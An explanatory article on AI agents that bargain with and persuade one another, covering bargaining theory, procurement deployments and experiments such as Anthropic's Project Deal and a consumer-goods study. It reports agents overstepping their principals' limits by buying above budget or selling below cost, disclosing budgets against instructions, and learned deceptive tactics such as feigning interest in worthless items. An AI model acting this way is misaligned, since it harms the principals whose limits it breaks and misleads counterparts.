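# AI agents that negotiate with and persuade one another: which capabilities decide the outcome

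## What does it mean for AI agents to negotiate with or persuade one another?

AI agents, which are software systems built on language models, have begun to bargain and argue with each other on behalf of people and companies. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which two copies of Google's model Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggled over a single item. The seller's agent had to get at least $1,000, the buyer's agent could pay at most $1,100, and neither knew the other's limit. The seller's agent opened at $2,000, and when the buyer's agent refused, it came down to $1,500. The buyer's agent offered $1,000, which the seller's agent turned down because it only matched the seller's minimum. The buyer's agent then offered $1,050, which would have given the seller a $50 gain. In a private note, which the software removed before forwarding the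 message, the seller's agent wrote that a higher price was possible, and it asked for $1,200. The two agents went on to close a deal, and no person took part after the opening instructions.

An AI agent in this sense pursues a goal over several steps and can act, for example by sending messages or closing a deal. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for, and its counterpart is the agent on the other side. The $1,000 and the $1,100 are reservation prices, the worst prices each party would accept rather than walk away. A party's reservation price usually comes from its outside option, which is what it gets without a deal. A buyer who can find the same item elsewhere for $1,100 has no reason to pay more here. The difference between the two reservation prices, here $100, is the surplus, the total gain to both sides from making a deal.

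### Dividing the surplus

Suppose a seller accepts no less than 60 and a buyer pays no more than 100. At a price p, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p. The total gain, or surplus, is 40 at any price because p cancels out, so the price only determines how they split it.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the surplus, based on four conditions. The bargain should leave no gain unclaimed, and two parties in identical positions should do equally well. The result should not depend on the units in which each side measures its gain, and it should not change if options the parties would not have chosen are removed. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains. Here the product is (p − 60)(100 − p), or −p² + 160p − 6,000. Its slope, 160 − 2p, reaches zero at p = 80, where each side gains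 20 and the product is 400. At a price of 90 the seller gains 30 and the buyer 10, so the product falls to 300 and the seller takes three quarters of the surplus.

Deng and colleagues use the same midpoint as their "fair price" and score each deal by the seller's share of the surplus minus one half, so a price of 90 scores 0.25. Calling the midpoint fair is questionable because Nash's rule takes the outside options as given, and a party with a better one gets a better price without arguing any better. If the buyer finds another shop that sells the item for 90, the buyer's reservation price drops to 90, the surplus with this seller shrinks to 30 and the Nash price falls to 75.

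The rule also leaves out the haggling, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled in 1982. In his model, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes any deal worth less to them. Each side's δ is the fraction of its value that a deal keeps after one round of waiting, so a patient party has a δ close to 1. If the seller opens, the seller's share of the surplus should be (1 − δ_buyer) / (1 − δ_buyer × δ_seller). With both at 0.9, that share is about 0.53, for a price of 81. If only the seller's δ drops to 0.8, the price falls to about 74. When both sides are equally patient, the price approaches Nash's 80 as their δ approaches 1.

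When Deng and colleagues told both of their agents the other's limit, the prices followed this pattern. The seller's agent moved first and had an advantage, and its share of the surplus stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied its costs. The model they used, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, is long out of date, and they offered the results as a proof of concept rather than an assessment of any model. Their measure has more lasting value, since it works for any pair of agents whose limits the experimenter knows.

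Outside the laboratory, each side hides its limit, so a worthwhile deal can fail. A seller who holds out for 95 against a buyer whose true limit is 90 loses a surplus of 30. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can rule out such losses when each party's limit is private. Deng and colleagues report a surprisingly high rate of trade for the Gemini agents, about 92%, compared with an upper bound of about 74% that theorists had derived for related settings. But they also note that no existing theory covers their exact set-up, so the comparison is loose.

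### Enlarging the surplus

When price is the only issue, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Both sides can gain if they also negotiate the delivery date. Suppose slower delivery saves the seller 30 and costs the buyer 10. The seller's reservation price then falls from 60 to 30 and the buyer's from 100 to 90, so the surplus rises from 40 to 60. Negotiation scholars call this creating value, and distinguish it from claiming value, which means taking a larger share of the surplus.

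The buyer will not accept slow delivery at the old price of 80, because its gain would drop from 20 to 10. Any price between 50 and 70 leaves both sides better off than prompt delivery at 80 did, and Nash's rule picks 60, which gives each side a gain of 30. To find this deal, the agents have to discover that delay costs the buyer only 10. But the buyer's agent has a reason to pretend that it costs 25, because the seller's agent could use the true figure to claim more of the gain.

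The buyer's agent also has to know the figure of 10. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper on how agents will affect markets, compares the two sides of a house sale. The seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, and an agent can easily learn that trade-off. The buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building and a dozen other things, and may be unable to say how much each is worth. Shahidi and colleagues expect the number of such considerations to be a good predictor of where people adopt agents.

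### Where persuasion differs

Negotiation changes what the parties agree to, while persuasion changes what one of them believes or answers. When the buyer's agent in the opening example raised its offer from $1,000 to $1,050, none of its beliefs had changed, and its limit was still $1,100.

Suppose the seller's agent in the 60-and-100 example argues that the item will last much longer than the buyer's agent had assumed, and the buyer's agent comes to value it at 130. The Nash price rises from 80 to 95, although neither side has made a concession. If the claim is true, the buyer's principal has learned something useful and the surplus is 70. If it is false, the surplus is still 40, and 35 of it goes to the seller.

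Persuasion can also happen when there is no deal to negotiate. For example, two agents compare their answers to a medical question, one argues for its own, and the other gives up its answer. Since there is no surplus to divide, it makes sense to measure whether the answer changed and whether it moved closer to the truth. Researchers mostly study negotiation and persuasion separately, though real bargaining mixes them. An agent that mentions a rival offer of 90 is trying to change the price by changing what the other side believes about its principal's outside option. A buyer's agent could hold firm on price and still be too ready to believe claims about rival offers.

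### From rules to ordinary language

Automated negotiation is much older than language models. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, count it among the founding topics of multi-agent systems research and describe the field's classic agents as programs with explicitly coded beliefs, goals and plans. Such a negotiating program had a utility function, a formula that gives every possible contract a score. For the buyer above, the score would be 100 − p, minus another 10 if delivery is slow. A second rule set how fast the program conceded. In Kasbah, a marketplace that Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes built at MIT in 1996, the owner of a selling agent entered a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, then picked one of a few curves along which the asking price would fall. The agent could not go below the lowest acceptable price, and anyone could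 work out why it had made an offer. It had the weakness that Bădică and colleagues describe in rule-based systems generally, which fail in situations their designers did not foresee.

Researchers next trained agents to negotiate from examples. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech, in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained neural networks on several thousand written negotiations between people dividing up books, hats and balls that each person valued differently. The networks then practised against each other for points. Without being programmed to do so, they learned to feign interest in an item worth nothing to them so that they could "concede" it later. When both sides kept learning during practice, their messages drifted away from recognisable English, so the researchers held one side fixed.

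Language models made most of this special training unnecessary. Deng and colleagues ran their agents on a page of plain instructions, telling the seller's agent that it was strategic, aggressive and patient and should get the highest price it could. But in early trials the agents tended to compromise on their minimum price, and sometimes treated it as a target, until the researchers stated repeatedly in the instructions that the limit was absolute. Such a limit is less reliable than the one written into Kasbah's code, because a language model usually follows its instructions but not always.

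Experiments have since grown much larger. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba through 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The two sides had to settle both a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew about demand. The agents agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations, but that rate is little indication of whether the terms were sensible. Among other things, Liang and Xu wanted to know whether delegated negotiators avoid contracts that lose money.

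### Who is on the other side in 2026

The economic case for using such agents starts with transaction costs. A deal with a surplus of 40 will not happen if it costs 50 to arrange. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs explain a good part of how firms and markets are organised. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents could do the work behind them (learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts, checking compliance) very cheaply. They add that an agent is limited by computing power rather than time, so it can start bargaining in January 2026 over a flat for the summer of 2027, and with many landlords at once. In Rubinstein's terms, such an agent is patient, which should get it a better price from a person in a hurry but no advantage over an equally patient machine.

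They also see drawbacks. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive more applications than they can handle, and firms may make their prices harder to compare once software compares them. They call the net effect on welfare an open empirical question and concede that such agents do not yet exist in the form they imagine.

Walmart's purchasing department is close to a textbook case of Coase's point. The company has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more human buyers would have cost more than they brought in. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* reports that the company handed these negotiations to a chatbot made by Pactum. According to Fortune (2021), a corporate customer sets up the system by specifying its targets for price, delivery, payment dates and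 quality, the trade-offs it would accept, and the limits it will not cross. The chatbot then asks the supplier questions to find out what it wants. In the vocabulary above, the customer supplies a utility function and a reservation price, and the chatbot looks for a second issue on which to create value.

The supplier in these conversations is a person. CWI's *Negotiating with a robot*, an undated article from the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, reports that Walmart used the chatbot for goods such as office supplies and shopping carts and cut its procurement costs by 3%. Tim Baarslag, who studies negotiation algorithms at CWI, said the ultimate goal is for two bots to close a deal on their own, but "we are not there yet". Such savings seem to be common. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that companies that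 automated negotiations consistently saved money compared with those that negotiated person to person, though that study covered electronic auctions as well as chatbots.

Since then, AI systems on the buyer's side have become more independent. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system now settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, an expert still approves the final agreement, and the telecom companies Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used similarly supervised systems for maintenance contracts. Pactum lets a company's buyers choose between negotiating themselves and leaving it to the AI agents (Pactum, 2026).

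In the accounts of Walmart, the AI negotiates with people on the supplier's side, and Revilla and Saenz describe automation on the buyer's side at Maersk and Vodafone. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a shift towards "human-to-machine" negotiation, so far for non-critical purchases. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) could easily give the impression that these companies' suppliers are machines too, because it names all three companies as users of AI negotiators while announcing the results of a competition in which AI agents played more than 180,000 negotiations against each other.

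In freight, the person on the other side may not know they are negotiating with an AI agent. The startup Chain sells American freight brokers an agent that haggles with trucking companies by email and text. The broker sets price limits, and the agent passes anything outside them to an employee. FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'* quotes Chain's chief revenue officer as saying that the carriers "generally think they're dealing with the broker they've always dealt with".

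The clearest commercial case with AI agents on both sides comes from Keelvar, a company whose software collects and compares bids from suppliers. In *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, Holland (2026), Keelvar's chief executive, uses the company's own data to count bidding rounds in which a buyer's agent received a bid from a supplier's agent. There were 74 in December 2025 and 1,420 in July 2026, about 8% of all rounds that July. July's count was nearly three times June's, so he treats the three-month average of 668 a month as the better guide. He predicts that such rounds will make up more than half of the total by the end of 2027.

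Holland's count includes any round in which at least one supplier bids through an agent, even if people enter all the other bids. The suppliers' agents do not converse. Each supplier encodes its pricing logic once, and its agent computes a bid for each request and revises it after automated feedback. Holland rejects the idea that language models make such structured data unnecessary. So the machine-to-machine trade he reports is more like Kasbah than like the two Gemini instances negotiating over $50. He also says that most of the growth in agent-run bidding comes from purchases that previously never went through any competitive process, which supports the economists on one point.

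On the available evidence, free-form bargaining between two language models still happens mostly in experiments and prototypes. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How MIT students taught AI agents to trade* describes a student-built marketplace in which software first checks whether a buyer and a seller overlap on price, quantity, timing, location and quality. The software opens a room only if they do, and their agents then make proposals until they agree or walk away. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let agents trade its employees' belongings in an internal trial called Project Deal.

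Agents from different companies need a common way to exchange messages before they can negotiate. Google's Agent2Agent protocol is one attempt, and Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) describes it as a standard that lets agents built by different firms share information and coordinate tasks. Such a standard transmits offers but doesn't improve them, and a supplier that connects an agent that negotiates poorly will lose money faster.

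There is less to report about agents that negotiate for private individuals. In October 2026 the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, citing India Today, reported in *মানুষের মতো দর–কষাকষি করতে এআই এজেন্টকে প্রশিক্ষণ দিচ্ছে অ্যানথ্রপিক* that Anthropic was still exploring agents that would negotiate contracts for people and was seeking lawyers' advice on keeping them within legal and ethical limits.

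## Does the more capable agent get the better deal, and at whose expense?

When two agents run on models from the same company, the one with the stronger model usually gets the better deal. The pattern is less reliable between models from different companies. Whether the other side ends up worse off depends on how much the stronger agent adds to the surplus and how much of the surplus it takes. Researchers tested this in a handful of experiments in 2025 and 2026, with goods ranging from ping-pong balls to simulated houses.

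### An office market with two grades of agent

Project Deal, the internal trial in which agents traded the belongings of Anthropic's employees, comes closest to a real market. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 volunteers from the San Francisco office took part in December 2025. Each first talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each volunteer's answers into instructions for their agent and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents met in a Slack channel, where software picked them in random order. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal.

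Nobody could step in once trading began, and the agents closed deals without asking their owners. They agreed on 186 sales from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The participants then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned only at the end that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Random assignment let Anthropic compare how the same person, with the same things to sell, did with each model.

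People closed 2.07 more deals on average when Opus represented them than when Haiku did (p = 0.001, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good). Anthropic also compared prices for 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other, and found that Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). For a lab-grown ruby, the Opus agent asked $60 and got $65 because several buyers wanted it, while the Haiku agent asked $40 and came down to $35. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, although the buyer and seller were the same two people.

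Anthropic compared prices for the same items across all 782 deals from the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are small, but the mean price was only $20.05 and the median was $12. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap compares different collections of goods, so $2.45 is a better estimate of what a buyer loses by having the weaker model. Even $2.45 may be too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and, as Anthropic points out, Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

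If the same two people trade the same bike, the seller's extra $27 comes from the buyer. It is less clear whether the two extra deals per person came at anyone's expense. An Opus agent may have arranged a sale that would otherwise never have happened, or it may have reached a buyer before somebody's Haiku agent did. Comparing people in the same market cannot distinguish these possibilities. Anthropic also estimated that a given item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but this result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

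### Did the losers notice?

Afterwards, the participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 was fair. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise that they are worse off.

The two averages are weaker evidence for this than they look. Because both ends of the scale stand for unfairness, deals that were bad for the buyer and deals that were bad for the seller can cancel out, so an average of 4 is compatible with many lopsided deals. A more direct test came from 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked what they had bought and sold in each. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance (p = 0.345). But with 28 people, only a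 split of at least 20 to 8 would be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

The test also made worse deals easier to notice, because participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, while a real customer sees only one. Somebody whose agent sold a bike for $38 has no second sale at $65 to compare it with, so customer satisfaction is a poor way to supervise such agents.

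### Telling the agent to be tough

Some participants asked for hard bargaining in their interviews, and others wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues. Anthropic had Claude read the transcripts and pick out the aggressive instructions. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic took that into account, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

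For buyers, the data do not quite support Anthropic's claim that the quality of the model "mattered much more" than the instructions. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions was $0.56, with a p-value of 0.778. That implies a margin of error of nearly $4 in either direction, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did without the experiment detecting it. The participants also chose their own instructions, and people who ask for toughness may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

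There are more general reasons for caution. The participants were volunteers from a single company trading with people they would see again, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. Claude represented both sides in every deal. Anthropic sells both models and its result favours the more expensive one, though random assignment makes it hard to dismiss the main price comparison on that ground.

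### Trading books after a five-minute chat

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste well but misjudged what he needed, and it had no way to ask him.

Anthropic's second experiment, *Project Swap* (published in September 2026), looked more closely at what agents know about their principals. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books and made deals with one another on a trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books by how interested they were in them, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one their agent would have given.

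Ten books make 45 pairs, and in 61% of them the agent preferred the same book as its principal did. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing at random would match about 50%, or roughly five fewer pairs. An agent that misjudges what its principal wants can negotiate well and still win a book the principal doesn't want. Anthropic found that the agents traded well with the information they had, and it attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what they did not know about their principals.

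Anthropic then repeated every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the outcome more than the instructions did. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure that everyone got a book. According to the French technology site Clubic, which puts the number of participants at 201, Opus agents scored 0.12 points higher than Haiku agents on how good a book they obtained, and ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones.

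This experiment is a better test of instructions than Project Deal, because the experimenters set the instructions themselves. The cooperative agents followed theirs, accepting a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones did, yet on average this left their principals only slightly worse off. But the experiment tested only one pair of instructions, in a market where nobody could lose more than a book they wanted.

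Another weakness of the score is that, according to Clubic, it uses Claude's ranking of the books instead of the person's own. The two rankings agreed on only 61% of pairs, so some of the 0.12 points probably came from books that the agents only thought their principals would like. Opus was better at getting the books it sought, but the participants may have gained less than the score implies.

### Weak sellers lose more than weak buyers

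In both of Anthropic's markets, Claude bargained with Claude. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from three developers bargain over consumer goods. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Five models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3), two from DeepSeek (V3 and R1) and two from Alibaba (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters). The researchers collected the retail prices of 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and properties, and used 50 of them in the main experiment.

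Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers had no access to real wholesale costs, so they used another model, GPT-4o, to estimate them. They gave the buyer's agent one of five budgets, set between 20% below the wholesale cost and 20% above the retail price. The agents had up to 30 rounds to reach a deal.

These models are all out of date, as are the two in Project Deal. *AI #196*, a November 2026 issue of thezvi's newsletter, notes the release of OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reviews the Anthropic models that have followed Opus 4.5. The results are therefore more useful for understanding what happens between unequal agents than for choosing a model.

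OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller. As a seller, however, it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level, so it did not earn the most. GPT-4.1 earned the highest total profit, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 12 times. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but lost too many sales. An agent that is good at holding its price can therefore be a bad choice for a shop that needs to close sales.

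The researchers also compared six sizes of Qwen2.5, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and better prices as sellers, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. This is cleaner evidence that capability matters than a comparison of models from different companies, because these six differ mainly in size.

Zhu and colleagues measured what a weak agent costs its principal by replacing one side in negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount shrank to 3.0%, and the buyer paid 2.1% more. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the discount grew to 17.4%, and the seller received 14.1% less. With the two Qwen models, sellers received around 7% less and buyers paid between 1% and 2% more.

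Zhu and colleagues calculated the 14% from the average sale price but describe it as lost profit, and a summary by Stanford's AI institute, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), repeats this. The loss of profit must be larger. If a shop buys something for $80 and its agent sells it for $86 instead of the usual $100, the price falls by 14% but the profit falls by 70%, from $20 to $6. The average sale price in the comparison was about $1.4 million, so the 14% must mostly reflect the property sales and is a poor guide to what would happen with phones.

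The difference between buyers and sellers is at least partly a product of the set-up. A buyer who normally gets 6.1% off pays about 6.5% more without the discount, and can lose more than that only if its agent agrees to pay above the retail price. A weak seller can lose much more, because only its own knowledge of the wholesale cost keeps it from accepting a lower price. Project Deal had no retail prices, and there the stronger model was worth about the same to a buyer ($2.45) as to a seller ($2.68).

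### Agents that overspend

A bad price is still a price that the principal agreed to consider. Some agents went further and broke the limits they had been given. The instructions told buyers' agents to reject any deal above the budget, and sellers' agents had to reject any deal below the wholesale cost. Zhu and colleagues counted how often each model failed to do so:

| Model | Bought above budget (%) | Sold below cost (%) |
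|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |

Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The buyer's agent got a discount and bought the phone for $900.

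The three weakest models in the comparison were the least reliable at staying within a spending limit, but among the others, reliability did not follow bargaining skill. The best bargainer, o3, overspent more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. So a principal can't assume that an agent that gets good prices will also respect a spending limit.

Buyer agents exceeded their budgets only when those budgets were below the retail price. In some of these negotiations the budget was also below the seller's cost, so the only correct move was to walk away, which several agents found difficult. Weak buyer agents, especially Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes kept asking for a lower price until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had made its final offer. When Qwen2.5-7B was the seller, it accepted a loss in almost 18.5% of cases when the buyer's budget was lowest.

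Agents for buyers with plenty of money tended to accept the first price that fit the budget, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap exists because a buyer who can't afford the retail price must get a discount or leave. But some agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price, though the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never did. In the conversations that the researchers read, the seller's agent often asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer's agent told it, despite instructions not to reveal the budget unless necessary, and the seller's agent then aimed for that number.

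Jiaxin Pei, the Stanford researcher on the team, told Stanford HAI in June 2025 that he would not let an AI negotiate his next car purchase. His team had deliberately used simple instructions without much tuning, and a commercial product could check the price against the budget with one line of ordinary code. That check would have stopped the over-budget $900 iPhone purchase, but it would not help a buyer with a $1,200 budget whose agent pays $990 for the phone when it could have paid $850.

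### A bigger surplus and a smaller share

The agents in the consumer experiment could negotiate only about price. In a negotiation over several issues, a stronger agent might increase the total surplus. The weaker agent could then be better off than it would be against an opponent as weak as itself, even if it got a smaller share.

In the example of the seller with a limit of 60 and the buyer with a limit of 100, prompt delivery at a price of 80 gave each side 20, and slow delivery raised the total surplus from 40 to 60. Suppose the seller has the stronger agent, and it discovers this. At a price of 65, the seller gains 35 and the buyer gains 25. The buyer's share falls from half to about 42%, but the buyer is still 5 better off than before. At a price of 75, the seller gains 45 and the buyer gains only 15. This deal is also more efficient than the original one, but the buyer is 5 worse off,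 and that 5 is part of the seller's extra 25.

In general, a party loses when its share shrinks by a larger factor than the surplus grows. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The deals at 65 and 75 have the same total, but only the first is a Pareto improvement.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, presented by Zhang, Chen and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines which of these happens as models improve. The researchers ran more than 5,000 plays of three games with over 30 models. The agents divide a set of items in one game, bargain over a treaty in another, and decide together how to spend a budget in the third. The researchers varied the agents' capability, their number (up to ten) and how strongly their interests conflicted.

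They measured each model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The rating uses the Elo system from chess, in which a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their comparisons. People on the site vote on chat answers rather than bargaining, so the ratings wouldn't necessarily predict how well a model negotiates.

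More capable agents increased joint efficiency and also extracted more from weaker agents. Zhang and colleagues place the shift from fair to exploitative play within the capability range of current leading models. They conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, as the price of 75 illustrates. Differences in capability affected outcomes less in the treaty game than in the other two games, so the harm to the weaker side depends on what the agents are negotiating about.

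Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of reasoning tokens, which is how much text a model may write to itself before it answers. More reasoning did not reliably improve bargaining results, so a customer with a weak model can't count on making up the difference by letting it reason for longer. The consumer experiment weakly supports this. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, earned more as a seller than the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3, but those models differ in many other ways too.

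### Measuring agents against perfect rationality

Unlike the other studies, Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment has a theoretical benchmark to compare the agents with. Only the buyer knows about demand, so a buyer who expects it to be high has a reason to act as if it will be low, because the seller may then settle for less. A rational seller knows this and treats each offer as a clue. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, both sides make the best offers they can given their beliefs, and they update those beliefs from each other's offers according to the rules of probability. Liang and Xu calculated this equilibrium for their game and used it as the benchmark.

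Perfectly rational players would need 1.25 rounds on average to agree, but the language models took 2.98. If delay does not reduce a deal's value, the models still realised 95.4% of the largest surplus any contract could have produced. If each extra round makes the deal less valuable, the delay destroys 21% to 34% of that surplus, depending on how patient the parties are. Liang and Xu treat this second case as a stress test, which seems right because software can exchange a few more offers in seconds, and few contracts lose a fifth of their value in that time.

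Stronger models created more value. The flagship models, the best from each company, realised 98.9% of the possible surplus, while the basic models realised 91.0%. The flagships took slightly longer (3.25 rounds versus 2.75), apparently because they kept proposing and rejecting contracts while basic models settled for an early rough guess. Basic models also accepted a contract that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations. Middle-tier models did so in 0.6%, and the flagships never did.

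A party that signs one of these loss-making contracts would have been better off with no deal, much like a seller that sold below cost in the consumer experiment. This can happen without a clever opponent, so a firm with a weak agent can lose money even to another weak agent.

When models negotiated against copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Neither side has the stronger model in these matches, so the differences must come from how each model behaves as a buyer or seller. Qwen concedes a lot when selling. Against the other companies' flagships, its flagship kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, while Google's Gemini kept 48% as a seller and got 67% as a buyer.

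Among models from the same company, stronger ones got a larger share of the surplus. Against a seller represented by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a buyer got 37.9% of the surplus when it also used GPT-5.2 and 35.2% when it used the weaker GPT-5-mini. In matches between models from the same company, swapping which side had the stronger model changed the split by about 17 percentage points.

The patience that the researchers wrote into the instructions had the largest influence on the division, accounting for 90% of the variation that their design could explain. This fits Rubinstein's model, in which the party that loses less by waiting gets more. It also shows that an instruction can matter a great deal when it changes what an agent believes about its own position. By contrast, the aggressive and ruthless instructions in Anthropic's experiments changed only how the agents bargained or what they aimed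 for.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues report that more capable agents extract more from weaker ones. Liang and Xu agree when both models come from the same company, but write that the advantage disappears when the models come from different companies. They present this result as a qualification of Project Deal, where upgrading an agent improved its terms. Both teams agree that capable agents create more surplus.

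Liang and Xu's main comparison between companies matched flagships against flagships, and that choice of opponents explains much of the result. These models are all highly capable, so capability had little room to make a difference, and the bargaining habits produced by each company's training were bound to stand out. The experiment shows that such habits can be worth a lot. It is much weaker evidence about a flagship from one company facing a basic model from another, the match that would worry a customer with a cheap agent.

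Zhang and colleagues look for a trend across more than 30 models. A model like Qwen's flagship, which is strong in general but gives away surplus as a seller, would be an exception to that trend, but the trend could still hold on average.

Liang and Xu argue that general leaderboards are a poor guide to how much money an agent will make for a firm, but Zhang and colleagues use one to rank their agents. Both can be right. If a customer knows nothing else about two models, the higher-rated one is probably the better choice. But a company about to delegate thousands of purchases should test the model in the role it will play, because a model that buys well may sell badly.

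Liang and Xu's figures also allow a rough estimate of whether the weaker side loses. Two basic agents realise 91.0% of the possible surplus and two flagships 98.9%. If replacing one basic agent with a flagship secured the whole improvement, the surplus would grow by less than 9%, and a counterpart who used to get half of it would be worse off with any share below 46%. If the 17-point swing within families is symmetrical, the weaker side's share would be about 41% or 42%. On these assumptions, the stronger agent gains more than it adds to the surplus, and the weaker agent loses the difference.

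The estimate ignores both the contracts that lose money and the differences between the families. It also applies to a simple contract with two terms, where even basic agents come close to the best possible result. A strong agent can add more in a negotiation with a dozen issues, or in one that weak agents would fail to conclude.

### Who can afford the stronger agent?

Companies already charge for better agents. Clubic reports that OpenAI reserves its personal agents, called dots and powered by GPT-6 Astra, for ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium subscribers. Meta charges people who exceed the free allowance of its model Muse. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who studies negotiations between agents, sees a benefit for people who never had the time or money for a professional negotiator. She also warns that inequalities in bargaining power could grow if the best agents go first to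 people who are already well off.

Zhu and colleagues had a similar worry about a shopper with a small model on a phone who faces a merchant with a large model in a data centre. They found that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. If that applied to ordinary purchases, someone who negotiates $30,000 of purchases a year would lose $600, and someone who negotiates $1,000 would lose $20. A subscription to a better agent costs both of them the same, so it becomes worthwhile for the bigger spender first. The smaller spender's losses may never be large enough to justify paying for one.

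In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. If everyone did, much of the price advantage would disappear. Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller raises the price of an item by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45. If both sides upgrade from Haiku, the price rises by only 23 cents, and both have paid for a more expensive model. If only one side then goes back to Haiku, it loses about $2.50 per item. In the sale of a second-hand bike, the company that sells the models would benefit most. In a supply contract, the upgrade would have other benefits too, since two flagship agents waste less of the surplus and do not sign contracts that lose money.

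## Which skills produce the advantage?

A stronger model may get a better deal because it is better at working out what the other side wants, choosing an opening offer or timing its concessions. It may also be better at trading one issue against another, calculating what a contract is worth, or planning over several turns. An overall result, such as the extra $2.68 that Opus sellers earned in Project Deal, combines the effects of all six skills.

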